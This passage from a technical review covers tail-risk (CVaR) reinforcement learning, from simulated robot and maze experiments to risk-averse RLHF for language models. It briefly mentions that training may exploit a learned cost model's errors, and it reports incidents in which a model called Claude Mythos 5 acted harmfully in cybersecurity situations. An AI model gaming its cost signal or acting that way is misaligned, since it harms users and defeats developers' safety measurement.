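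Blindness can also be partial. If the tail is not completely flat, the algorithm still learns to make the worst episodes less bad, but it ignores what went right in the others and may settle on an overly cautious policy. Even without blindness, more samples improve the estimate of the local slope, but following that slope leads only to a local optimum. More samples also cannot make a memoryless policy do what requires memory.

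### Starting near the average and sampling hard conditions

Greenberg and colleagues proposed two remedies and combined them in an algorithm called CeSoR. One is to begin with the plain average and tighten the risk level gradually. At update $m$ of $M$, the algorithm uses

$$\alpha' = \max\left(\alpha,\ 1-(1-\alpha)\frac{m}{0.8M}\right).$$

With a target risk level of 0.05 and 250 updates, the risk level $\alpha'$ is 0.525 after 100 updates and reaches 0.05 after 200. While $\alpha'$ is large, successful episodes count towards the update, so the agent can learn to reach the target before the algorithm concentrates on the worst episodes.

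The other remedy is to sample difficult conditions more often, using the cross-entropy method. The developer must be able to control part of the environment, such as how often the guard appears. After each batch, the algorithm refits the distribution of conditions to roughly the worst 20% of episodes, so later batches contain more such conditions. A fifth of each batch still comes from the original distribution, in case the agent's weaknesses change.

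Reweighting corrects for the oversampling. If the algorithm raises the guard's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, an episode with a guard gets a weight of 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 and one without gets 0.8/0.4 = 2. The guard episodes then have a total weight of 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, which is the guard's probability in the real environment. Greenberg and colleagues showed that sampling directly from the tail would reduce the variance of the gradient by a factor of $\alpha$, which would make up for the discarded episodes. Wang and colleagues' lower bound does not rule this out, because it assumes the agent cannot choose the conditions.

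In the 2022 experiments, the maze agent learned the long path only when training combined oversampling with gradual tightening. With oversampling alone, it still overlooked that path. Gradual tightening alone taught it the short path, which is best on average, and it kept taking that path after the risk level fell.

In a driving game at $\alpha = 0.01$, the agent had to follow an erratic driver who braked hard in 0.2% of manoeuvres. The standard CVaR gradient did worse than ordinary training, even on CVaR. CeSoR reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the baselines. In a third task, allocating servers to user requests, the standard CVaR agent kept eight servers running at all times, while the CeSoR agent kept five and added more when demand peaked.

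*CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026), a paper on when to stop a random process, still tightens the risk level gradually. It also lists blindness to success as a flaw of the standard estimator. But relying on gradual tightening alone is risky, as the maze shows, because an agent first trained on something close to the average outcome may never leave the policy that is best on average.

### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

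In many tasks, an agent has to be careful only in some states. A driver on an empty road can behave the same way whether or not rare accidents are the main concern. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, therefore built the policy from two parts:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = w(s)\,\pi'(a\mid s) + (1-w(s))\,\pi^n(a\mid s).$$

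Here $\pi^n$ is a risk-neutral policy, trained to maximise the average return, and $\pi'$ is an adjustable policy. The weight $w(s)$ is the probability of following $\pi'$ in state $s$. The CVaR gradient trains $\pi'$ and $w$ on the worst episodes, while a separate algorithm trains $\pi^n$ on every episode collected so far. $\pi^n$ helps the agent succeed early on, so the tail is no longer flat. The mixing is a training aid, and $w(s)$ can approach 0 or 1 in every state, leaving almost no mixing.

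In a version of the maze, the agent learned to rely on $\pi'$ mainly near the start, where the two paths divide, and on $\pi^n$ further along. Training with the standard CVaR gradient failed to produce a reasonable policy in this maze. Luo and colleagues also tested simulated robots that could run in either direction, with noisy rewards on one side. At $\alpha = 0.2$ and 15 episodes per batch, only three episodes in each batch are in the tail. Two of the robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, stayed close to where they began when trained with the standard method, but ran away from the noisy side when trained with the mixture.

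The method depends on risk-neutral and risk-averse policies agreeing in most states, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) tested it on a simulated lunar lander with an added random reward for landing on the right, which had an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 100. A risk-neutral agent should therefore land on the right, but a risk-averse one should land on the left because the worst fifth of these rewards average about −70. The mixture ended up with the risk-neutral policy.

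### Keeping every episode by capping

Mead and colleagues propose keeping all episodes but ignoring differences among the good ones. In terms of cost, every episode that costs less than a threshold $b$ counts as if it had cost exactly $b$. Since

$$\max(C,b) = b + (C-b)^+,$$

minimising the average capped cost is the same as minimising the expected excess over $b$, the inner problem that Bäuerle and Ott solved by dynamic programming.

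Capping makes a difference because ordinary reinforcement learning compares each episode with an average. In the delivery robot's batch, the average capped cost is 11.4, and 29 episodes have a capped cost of 10. Each is 1.4 better than average, so the algorithm makes the actions in those episodes slightly more likely. The standard CVaR gradient gives all 29 episodes a weight of zero.

Capping alone would not cure blindness. If the worst outcome costs 32 and the threshold is also 32, every episode counts as 32. Mead and colleagues therefore keep the threshold below the cost of some poor policy, such as doing nothing, so that any episode that does better than this counts as an improvement. They otherwise adjust the threshold towards the current policy's VaR. They compared the method with the standard gradient and with a version that uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning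 algorithm, on the worst episodes only. In a harder version of the guarded maze at $\alpha = 0.05$, they trained each method six times:

| Method | Learned the CVaR-optimal path | Learned the risk-neutral path | Did not learn to reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| PPO on the worst episodes | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The result depends on how the developer limits the threshold. In both mazes that Mead and colleagues tested, the theoretically correct limit, the VaR of the best policy, worked worse than looser ones. The agent settled on the short path before it found the long one. In the lunar lander, the cost of doing nothing was not a good enough limit, so the researchers first had to train a risk-neutral policy to find a better one.

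*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) addresses the same waste by adding a second gradient that improves the VaR itself. A separate network estimates the VaR.

### Predicting whether an episode will end in the tail

Another source of noise in CVaR training is that the excess over the threshold is known only at the end of an episode, so it is hard to identify which of many actions caused it. More samples would eventually average this noise out, but a better signal can reduce it sooner.

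One method is to learn the whole distribution of future costs and choose the action with the lowest CVaR at each step. This repeats the mistake of recalculating the tail partway through an episode. Luo and colleagues cite counterexamples by Lim and Malik in which the method does not find the best policy for either static or nested CVaR. The method also mostly failed in Luo and colleagues' own tests.

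Kim and Min (2026), in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*, split the excess into two quantities that an agent can learn step by step. They use payoffs, but the same idea works for costs. Let $s$ be the unused part of the threshold. For each state, action and value of $s$, the agent learns:

- $G$, the probability that the remaining cost will exceed $s$, so that the episode ends in the tail.
- $F$, the expected remaining cost, with episodes that end outside the tail counted as zero.

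The expected excess is then $F - sG$, and the agent chooses the action that makes this smallest. If an action has an immediate cost $c$, and $F'$ and $G'$ are the values at the next step, then

$$G = \mathbb{E}[G'], \qquad F = \mathbb{E}[F' + c\,G'].$$

Every cost now enters the calculation as soon as it occurs, weighted by the chance that the episode will end in the tail.

In the safe/gamble example, with a threshold of 10 and a first cost of 10, the agent has $s = 0$ left. Gambling costs 15 with probability 0.2, so $G' = 0.2$ and $F' = 3$. After a first cost of 0, playing safe keeps the total below 10, so both values are zero. At the start, $G = 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ and $F = 0.5 \times (3 + 10 \times 0.2) = 2.5$. The expected excess is $2.5 - 10 \times 0.1 = 1.5$, which matches the result from dynamic programming.

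To counter blindness, Kim and Min also make the agent more cautious in some training episodes than in others. They draw each episode's starting threshold at random around the current best estimate, and narrow the range as training goes on.

They tested the method at $\alpha = 0.1$ on two small problems with payoffs, where a higher CVaR is better:

| Problem | Risk-neutral policy | Kim and Min's method | Best possible |
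|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.96 | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| Grid with obstacles | −58.37 | −55.84 | −53.34 |

The method closed about 90% of the gap in the tree but only half of it in the grid. There it also had to start from a risk-neutral policy. Otherwise, the agent failed to find a good path even when random thresholds varied its caution, so the thresholds alone were not enough to prevent blindness. The theory also assumes that no single total has a positive probability, which is often false for harm.

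### Redistributing the penalty

Muni and colleagues' reward redistribution needs only one learned quantity, because it penalises each increase in the overrun when it happens. Take a threshold of 10 and five steps that cost 0, 6, 7, 0 and 5:

| Step | Cost | Total so far | Penalty in the original method | Redistributed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 0 | 3 |
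| 4 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 18 | 8 | 5 |

The redistributed penalties show that steps 3 and 5 caused the overrun, but redistribution changes only the timing of the signal. An episode that stays below its threshold still gets no penalty at any step, so redistribution alone cannot distinguish a good episode from a mediocre one.

The learning algorithm that Muni and colleagues built on it makes up for some of this by reusing data. The next state and the cost of an action do not depend on the threshold, so after every step the agent works out the penalty under every threshold in the grid and updates its estimates for all of them. At the lowest thresholds every cost counts, so the agent also learns from episodes that a strict threshold would ignore.

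Muni and colleagues tested the algorithm on a robot that crosses a grid with craters, using 5,000 threshold values. For risk levels $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 1, its policies closely matched those that dynamic programming found with known transition probabilities, except between 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route changes and the results varied more. The bound on the error grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, so the thresholds have to be spaced 50 times more closely at $\alpha = 0.01$ than at $\alpha = 0.5$ for the same guarantee. In their experiments, Muni and colleagues, like Kim and Min, stored a separate value for every combination of state, threshold and action, which is impossible for a language model.

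## Enforcing tail constraints in simulated control tasks

Most experiments with simulated robots maximise reward subject to a limit on tail risk. Training then has to find the policy, the threshold $b$ and the weight of the penalty for breaking the limit.

### Learning the policy, threshold and penalty together

Let $d$ be the highest CVaR the developer accepts. With the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula, the penalised problem is

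$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\theta,\,b}\ \ \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\left(b + \frac{\mathbb{E}[(C-b)^+]}{\alpha} - d\right),$$

where $\theta$ are the weights of the policy and $\lambda$ is the penalty multiplier. In 2014 Borkar and Jain, in *Risk-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, proposed an offline algorithm for CVaR-constrained problems and a learning version that works at two speeds. Chow and colleagues, in their paper on percentile risk criteria, use three. After each batch of episodes, their algorithm makes three changes:

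1. It raises $b$ if more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the episodes cost more than $b$, and otherwise lowers it.
2. It moves the policy towards higher reward and a smaller excess over $b$, using the CVaR gradient.
3. It raises $\lambda$ if the estimated CVaR is above $d$, and otherwise lowers it.

All three step sizes shrink during training, but at different rates. For example, if the steps at update $k$ are $k^{-0.6}$ for the threshold, $k^{-0.8}$ for the policy and $k^{-1}$ for the multiplier, then after a million updates the policy's step is about 16 times smaller than the threshold's, and the multiplier's is about 16 times smaller than the policy's. The threshold can therefore settle near the current policy's VaR before the policy changes much, and the policy can settle before the multiplier does. This let Chow and colleagues analyse each quantity as if the slower ones were constant.

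They proved that the policy converges with probability one to a locally optimal policy. The proof assumes that episodes have bounded length, that action probabilities vary smoothly with the weights, and that some policy stays strictly within the limit. "Locally optimal" means that no small change to the weights gives a better policy within the limit, but a very different policy may be much better.

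A local search can also get stuck at a policy that violates the constraint. In the earlier example, one action always gives a reward of 5, and the other gives 10 nine times in ten and otherwise nothing. An agent that takes the risky action more than half the time has a CVaR of 0 at $\alpha = 0.05$, so a small change in how often it takes that action doesn't reduce the violation. If the multiplier reaches its ceiling, the algorithm doubles the ceiling, but a larger multiplier doesn't help because the slope it multiplies is zero.

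The result is also optimal only among the policies the algorithm searches. The version that updates after whole episodes uses memoryless policies. A second version, an actor-critic, uses the augmented state. It estimates future costs during an episode, so it can update the policy at every step, but those estimates must be updated at a fourth, still faster speed. Its convergence proof assumes that samples come from a discounted distribution over states. Chow and colleagues left to future work the case where samples come from the agent simply following its policy.

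They tested both versions on a buyer who must purchase a good within 20 steps, while its price doubles with probability 0.65 and halves otherwise. They limited CVaR to 3 at $\alpha = 0.05$ and sampled 500,000 episodes.

| Algorithm | Average cost | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-episode, no limit | 1.18 | 4.46 |
| Whole-episode, CVaR limit | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Actor-critic, no limit | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit (two variants) | 1.33 and 1.34 | 2.15 and 2.21 |

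The actor-critic met the limit at a much lower average cost, but memory can't explain the difference. The buyer's state includes the step number and each step of waiting has a fixed cost, so even a memoryless buyer can calculate the cost so far.

All the constrained policies stayed well below the limit of 3, which Chow and colleagues attribute to local optima. They suggest mixing in the unconstrained policy until the limit is just met, arguing that CVaR is convex. Some mix does meet the limit exactly, but CVaR is not convex when an agent chooses between policies at random. If the agent uses the unconstrained whole-episode policy 41% of the time, the weighted average of the two policies' CVaRs is 3, but the CVaR of the mix is 3 or higher.

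A second test, on choosing advertisements, had a tighter limit. The worst outcomes in this test are the lowest numbers of clicks, and the worst 5% had to average at least 0.12. The constrained agents achieved 0.126 and 0.137, but they averaged 28% and 56% fewer clicks overall than their unconstrained counterparts.

### Learning the distribution of future costs

Deep reinforcement learning usually trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected cost from the current state onwards. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, replaced this with a distributional safety critic, which estimates both the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of future cost. They treat future cost as normally distributed, so that

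$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \mu + \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma,$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. At $\alpha = 0.1$ this is the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations.

The normal approximation is poor for rare harm. If the cost is 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise zero, the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ is 100, but the approximation gives 27.5. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the true value is 10 and the approximation gives 18.5. Later versions estimate a set of quantiles instead, which avoids this error.

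WCSAC also omits the augmented state, so its policy depends only on the current state. At each step, its critic estimates the tail of the costs still to come. The same recalculation partway through made the agent in the safe/gamble example play safe when it should have gambled.

WCSAC nevertheless reduced the tail in a small navigation task, where a simulated robot had to reach a goal past a hazardous area. The limit was 15, and the researchers ran 300 test episodes for each method:

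| Method | Limit applies to | Average cost | Average of the worst 10% | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | nothing | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | average cost | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC | CVaR at α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

Limiting the average cost reduced it by a third, but the resulting policy's tail was two and a half times that of the unconstrained policy.

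The table also shows that the tail objective was not strictly necessary. Under SAC-Lagrangian, the worst tenth of episodes account for 14.2 of the average cost of 14.3, so almost all the remaining episodes had zero cost. Because costs here are never negative, limiting the average to 1.5 would have guaranteed a CVaR of at most 15. Yang and colleagues did not include an average limit that strict in the comparison.

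### Constraining each update

A Lagrangian method may break its limit many times before it converges. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) instead allows only a small change to the policy at each update and chooses the change so that, by a local approximation, the new policy still meets the limit. CPO limits average cost. Tangri and Calliess extended it to value-at-risk, using an inequality that holds for any distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ when $z$ is above the mean:

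$$P(C \ge z) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (z-\mu)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is at most $\alpha$ when

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\alpha}-1} \le z.$$

At $\alpha = 0.05$, the average must be at least 4.4 standard deviations below $z$. If costs were normally distributed, 1.6 would be enough.

Any policy that meets the same condition also has a CVaR of at most $z$. In the adversary's description, CVaR exceeds the average cost by the covariance between the multiplier $Q$ and the cost, which is at most the product of their standard deviations. Since $Q$ averages 1 and never exceeds $1/\alpha$, its standard deviation is at most $\sqrt{1/\alpha - 1}$.

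The state must include the accumulated cost for the method to estimate the variance, because the square of the total cost is the sum over steps of $c_t^2 + 2y_tc_t$, where $y_t$ is the cost accumulated before step $t$. If the average cost is above $z$, the algorithm constrains the average until the inequality applies again.

Tangri and Calliess proved a bound on how far a single update can exceed the limit, but the bound is loose. It includes a factor of about 1,400 when the discount factor is 0.99 and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between successive policies is capped at 0.01.

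Each of the two tests used five training runs per method. In the first, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid. Each snow tile costs 2, while each ice tile costs 0.5 plus a 10% chance of slipping, which adds 10. Six ice tiles cost 9 on average, compared with 12 for six snow tiles, but they carry an 11% chance of slipping at least twice, for a total of 23 or more. The constraint allowed at most a 5% chance of a total cost above 15. The agent trained using CPO with a limit on average cost crossed on ice. A method with a CVaR limit met the constraint on average but still had violations, and only the new method switched entirely to snow.

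In the second test, a four-legged robot had to run while emptying its battery in no more than 10% of episodes. With a large battery, the untrained robot was already within the limit, and it never emptied the battery while training with the new method. With a battery a tenth the size, the robot began training outside the limit. Only the new method brought battery use under control while keeping the robot's running competitive, but the robot emptied its battery in some episodes before then. Training without any failures therefore depends on a safe starting policy.

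### Exploring optimistically

An agent that avoids anything with a high estimated tail cost may never discover that its estimate is wrong. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with an algorithm called ORAC, which trains several critics from different random starting weights and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. While collecting data, the agent shifts its actions towards those with a high optimistic estimate of reward and a low optimistic estimate of tail cost. The final policy omits this shift.

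One test of ORAC used a version of the guarded maze with separate costs. The long path always costs 4. The short path costs 2, or 20 if the guard is there. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short path costs 4.7 on average. Both paths meet a limit of 5 on average, but only the long one meets it at $\alpha = 0.05$. Over ten training runs, WCSAC learned the long path six times and ORAC ten times. With a 10% chance of a guard, WCSAC succeeded three times and ORAC eight. SAC-Lagrangian always took the short path.

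The benefit was smaller on Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. In PointGoal1 a robot drives to a series of goals past fixed hazards, and in PointButton1 it presses buttons while obstacles move around. McCarthy and colleagues shortened the episodes to 400 steps, set the limit at 10 and trained each method ten times:

| Task and method | Reward | CVaR at α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
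| PointGoal1, WCSAC | 32.1 | 10.6 |
| PointGoal1, ORAC | 32.8 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1, WCSAC | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| PointButton1, ORAC | 11.2 | 12.7 |

These differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The larger contrast is with SAC-Lagrangian, which had a reward of 35.1 and a CVaR of 31.0 in PointGoal1. Relative to SAC-Lagrangian, CVaR fell by two thirds and reward fell by less than a tenth.

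That was not true of a simulated building whose controller must keep the temperature comfortable through random power cuts. At $\alpha = 0.05$, WCSAC and ORAC met the limit of 720, while SAC-Lagrangian exceeded it at 861. But WCSAC and ORAC were worse at limiting demand on the grid, scoring −1,418 and −1,299 compared with −606 for SAC-Lagrangian.

### Policies that see the accumulated cost

*Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024), by a different team from the one behind WCSAC, is the most direct study of memory. It gives the policy the quantile of the cost so far, meaning its rank among the costs that the agent might have accumulated by that state. This quantile is a rescaled version of the augmented state, and a separate network learns the rescaling.

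They first solved a ten-step toy problem by brute force, with a cost limit of 15:

| Limit applies to | Best reward without memory | Best reward with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| Worst 50% | 12.07 | 14.40 |
| Worst 10% | 9.40 | 13.93 |

Memory makes no difference under the average limit, as theory predicts, but raises the reward by 48% under the strictest limit. These figures compare the best policies in each class, so they don't show that an algorithm can learn those policies.

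In a second toy problem, a trained agent did use its memory. At each of five steps it chose 10 or 5, which set both its reward and its cost for that step, with a limit of 40 on total cost in the worst 10% of runs. It became less likely to choose 10 as its accumulated cost rose. But it didn't need to remember anything, because the only randomness came from its own choices. Choosing 10 at three fixed steps and 5 at the other two always gives a total cost of 40.

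The robot tasks were PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, each with a cost limit of 25 applied to the worst 90%, 50% and 10% of episodes. The new algorithm met all six limits, while WCSAC exceeded five and exactly reached the other. However, the new algorithm received less reward than WCSAC in all six cases, and its reward was negative in five. On the worst 10% in PointGoal1, it had a tail cost of 20.0 and a reward of −3.7, against 25.0 and 4.1 for WCSAC.

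Memory should permit higher rewards, so something else must have made the agent cautious. The cause may be how Yang and colleagues split the limit on an episode into limits at each state. They add a quantile of past cost to a quantile of future cost. This sum is an upper bound on the quantile of the total, so the limit the agent must meet is stricter than the real one. The two algorithms also update the policy differently. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

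### Where tail control worked and where it failed

The comparisons so far use different tasks, limits and risk levels. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (October 2026), Tetteh and Fleming applied one test to many methods. Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps and had a cost budget of 25. They called a policy tail-safe if the ten highest-cost episodes out of 100 test episodes had an average cost of no more than 25.

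They began with five standard algorithms that limit average cost, on three navigation tasks. The tails were 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, but most of these policies had also broken the average limit. In PointGoal1, the three algorithms that did the task well had average costs of 47 to 52 and tails of 110 to 134. Across the whole study, three navigation results met the average limit and still had a large tail:

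| Task | Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Worst 10% | Share of all cost in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |
| PointPush1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 8 | 76 | 95% |
| PointPush1 | OQ-SAC | −0.1 | 20 | 204 | about 100% |

OQ-SAC is Tetteh and Fleming's own variant of ORAC. None of the three policies did its task well, so the results don't show a useful agent with hidden tail risk. But they show that a developer who checked only the average would have approved a policy whose cost in the worst tenth of episodes was eight times the budget.

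Next, Tetteh and Fleming looked at 38 archived training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1, each with a single random seed. The runs belonged to four families:

- **Feasibility gating (13 runs).** A network predicts whether the agent can still avoid a violation, and the agent pursues reward only where it can.
- **Budget as state (4 runs).** The agent sees its remaining budget and gets a penalty for overspending, as in the method of Sootla and colleagues.
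- **Tail-driven multiplier (12 runs).** The penalty follows the tail of the ten latest training episodes. The worst 10% of ten episodes is a single episode, so this signal is very noisy.
- **Tail critic (9 runs).** A network predicts 32 quantiles of future cost for each state and action.

Every family failed in the same way, with the return falling towards zero as the penalty grew while the tail stayed above about 130 in PointGoal1 and 200 in PointButton1. Only 17 policies from PointGoal1, one of them unconstrained, had the full set of test measurements, and none was tail-safe. The budget-as-state runs, which are the closest to a test of memory, suggest that showing the agent its remaining budget isn't enough, but the evidence is weak because there were only four runs with one seed each.

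The last experiment compared OQ-SAC, SAC-Lagrangian and a Lagrangian version of PPO on four navigation and four locomotion tasks. No method was tail-safe on any navigation task. In locomotion, OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on three tasks and in four of five runs on the fourth. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 308 and a tail cost of 597, while OQ-SAC had zero cost and a return of 2,868.

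The tail objective did not explain the difference there. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised average cost and another without optimistic exploration were also tail-safe in every run on the two tasks where the researchers tried them. In single runs, SAC-Lagrangian became tail-safe on HalfCheetah when trained to an average cost of 10 instead of 25, and on Hopper when trained to an average cost of 5. An average cost of 2.5, a tenth of the budget, would guarantee tail safety.

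Tail constraints are easier to meet in locomotion than in navigation because a locomotion robot incurs a cost only while it exceeds a speed limit. It can run just below the limit in every episode and keep much of its reward. OQ-SAC stayed within the cost budget in all 200 HalfCheetah episodes, with a median return of 2,931. In navigation, the layout changes every episode and hazards may lie between the robot and its goal. Safe episodes in PointGoal2 earned almost no reward, and OQ-SAC stayed within budget in only 7% of its PointButton1 episodes.

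Tetteh and Fleming propose that a tail is controllable when safe episodes with high returns are frequent. Part of this follows from arithmetic, because if ten of the 100 episodes exceed the budget, the worst ten must average more than the budget. Every tail-safe policy therefore keeps over 90% of its episodes within budget. It is harder to tell whether no such policies exist in navigation or training failed to find them.

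Other results suggest that training is at least partly responsible. In PointGoal1, the 2024 algorithm with memory earned nothing but kept its worst 10% within the same budget, so the tail constraint can be met there at zero return. ORAC kept most of its reward in a shorter PointGoal1 with a milder risk level. It also trained on at least 12,500 episodes, whereas a million steps of full-length navigation is only about 1,000 episodes. OQ-SAC used a fixed multiplier in each task, so its penalty did not increase when the agent broke the limit.

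Tetteh and Fleming also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one run per setting. With one hazard, the return was 27.9 and the tail was 40.9. With eight, the return was similar at 26.8 but the tail was 177, and with sixteen the return fell to 6.8 and the tail rose to 397. The run with two hazards did not fit this trend, with a return of −0.4 and a tail of 116, so these single runs are weak evidence of the effect of any particular number of hazards.

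### What carries over to fine-tuned models

Simulators are good for finding flaws in a method because they record every cost exactly and let an agent fail thousands of times without harming anyone. The locomotion results also suggest that researchers should try a stricter limit on the average cost as a baseline before crediting a tail objective with making a language model safer.

The success rates are much harder to transfer to fine-tuning. A robot controller usually starts from random weights, and several of the failures above occurred because it never found a good policy. Fine-tuning starts from a model that can already do many tasks. The model can also often decline a request, while a robot stuck in a hazard incurs a cost at every step. However, the cost of a response usually comes from a learned cost model, and training may exploit that model's errors. Tetteh and Fleming used low-dimensional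 sensor readings and one cost signal, so their results don't cover several kinds of harm at once.

The tails in these tasks also cover a far larger share of outcomes than the tails that concern developers of language models. At $\alpha = 0.1$, 100 of every 1,000 episodes fall in the tail.

These tests also don't settle whether agents need to randomise, because Tetteh and Fleming switched off the policy's randomness during testing and always took its average action. A language model normally samples its output, so its tail includes harmful responses that it gives only occasionally to the same prompt.

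## Tail objectives applied to language models

A language model can respond harmfully because the prompt was difficult or because sampling happened to produce a bad response to an ordinary one. Developers can tell these cases apart by sampling many responses to the same prompt. Before applying a tail objective, they therefore have to decide whether to look for the worst responses to each prompt or the worst responses across all prompts.

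### Which responses make up the tail

Suppose a developer tests two models on 100 equally common prompts, and each harmful response costs 1. One model has a single bad prompt, to which it always responds harmfully, and it never responds harmfully to the other 99. The other model has scattered failures and responds harmfully to every prompt 1% of the time. Both models have an expected cost of 0.01, but their CVaR at α = 0.05 depends on how the developer calculates it:

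| Calculation | One bad prompt | Scattered failures |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR over all responses | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CVaR per prompt, averaged over prompts | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| CVaR across prompts of each prompt's average cost | 0.2 | 0.01 |

CVaR over all responses pools the responses to every prompt, and harmful responses make up a fifth of the worst 5% for either model. CVaR per prompt takes the worst 5% of responses to each prompt. The bad prompt has a CVaR of 1 and the other 99 have 0, for an average of 0.01. With scattered failures, every prompt has a CVaR of 0.2. The objective in the last row ranks prompts by average cost, so it detects the bad prompt but is barely affected by the scattered failures.

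When CVaR is taken over all responses, the adversary who changes probabilities can make the bad prompt up to 20 times as common. With a per-prompt CVaR, the adversary can change the probabilities of the responses to each prompt but not of the prompts themselves. A per-prompt objective therefore suits a developer who knows what users will ask, but it gives little protection if users start to ask something worse.

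A per-prompt CVaR objective would also have been a poor fit for Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. The triggering situation was rare, but when Anthropic recreated it, Claude Mythos 5 acted harmfully about 80% of the time. With a yes-or-no cost, cutting that rate to 10% would leave the per-prompt CVaR at α = 0.05 unchanged.

CVaR over all responses is never lower than the average per-prompt CVaR, because the CVaR of a mixture of distributions is at least the weighted average of their individual CVaRs. An upper limit on CVaR over all responses therefore also limits the per-prompt average. If the model always gives the same response to a given prompt, each prompt has only one possible cost, so the average per-prompt CVaR equals the average cost.

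The per-prompt version needs many responses to each prompt, since only one in 20 falls in the worst 5%. The pooled version needs only one response per prompt, but it compares scores across prompts. A reward model trained only on preferences between responses to the same prompt does not support such comparisons, because only the differences between its scores for one prompt are meaningful. A classifier that labels text as toxic or harmless avoids this problem, as does a cost model trained with safety labels.

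### Trimming each batch to its worst responses

Chaudhary and colleagues call their method Risk-Averse RLHF. At each update, the model writes one response to each of 128 prompts. The algorithm learns from all of them for the first 30 updates, then drops more and more of the best-scoring ones until, 95% of the way through training, it keeps only the worst-scoring fraction α. This schedule is a version of Greenberg and colleagues' gradual tightening of α. In a film-review task with α = 0.4 and 194 updates, the algorithm keeps 90 responses at update 107 and reaches the target risk level, 52 responses, only for the last ten updates.

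Risk-Averse RLHF trims across the whole batch, so the tail is over all responses. It applies PPO to the bad responses it keeps and compares each with the prediction of a critic trained on those same responses. A bad response that scores better than predicted can therefore become more likely. This departs from the CVaR gradient, which compares each bad response with the threshold and makes all of them less likely.

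Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on three text-completion tasks. The model had to finish film reviews positively, and to continue Wikipedia discussion comments and web text without toxicity. A sentiment classifier and a toxicity classifier provided both the rewards and the evaluation scores. The table gives average scores for GPT-2 (117 million parameters) on the prompts with the worst opening text. Higher scores are better, and the ranges are standard deviations over three training runs.

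| Task | Untrained GPT-2 | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-Averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (sentiment) | −2.61 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Wikipedia comments (non-toxicity) | 0.35 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| Web text (non-toxicity) | 1.66 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

The gains on the two toxicity tasks are several times the variation between runs. The gain on film reviews is larger but much less certain. In a single run with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the film-review score on the worst prompts rose from −1.51 to −1.11.

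These tasks involve no user requests, so the experiments did not measure helpfulness. The nearest substitute is perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a fixed set of good texts. On film reviews, perplexity was higher with the tail objective than with ordinary RLHF, at 47.4 compared with 44.3 for GPT-2 and 23.0 compared with 22.1 for GPT-J. The model did not simply repeat a positive word to raise its score, and its responses were about as long as those from ordinary RLHF.

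More surprisingly, Risk-Averse RLHF also scored better over all prompts, with the average for GPT-J rising from 1.01 to 1.24. Ordinary RLHF maximises the average of reward minus the drift penalty, so another method cannot beat it on that measure if both find their best policies. Either ordinary training had not reached its best policy, or the risk-averse model got its extra reward by drifting further from the reference policy.

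The higher perplexity fits the second explanation, and Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that the model made more aggressive adjustments. When they lowered α from 0.4 to 0.2 on film reviews, the average reward rose from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. Some of the improvement on the worst prompts may therefore come from stronger training in general. To find out how much, a developer could weaken the drift penalty in ordinary RLHF until the two models' perplexities matched, then compare the worst prompts again.

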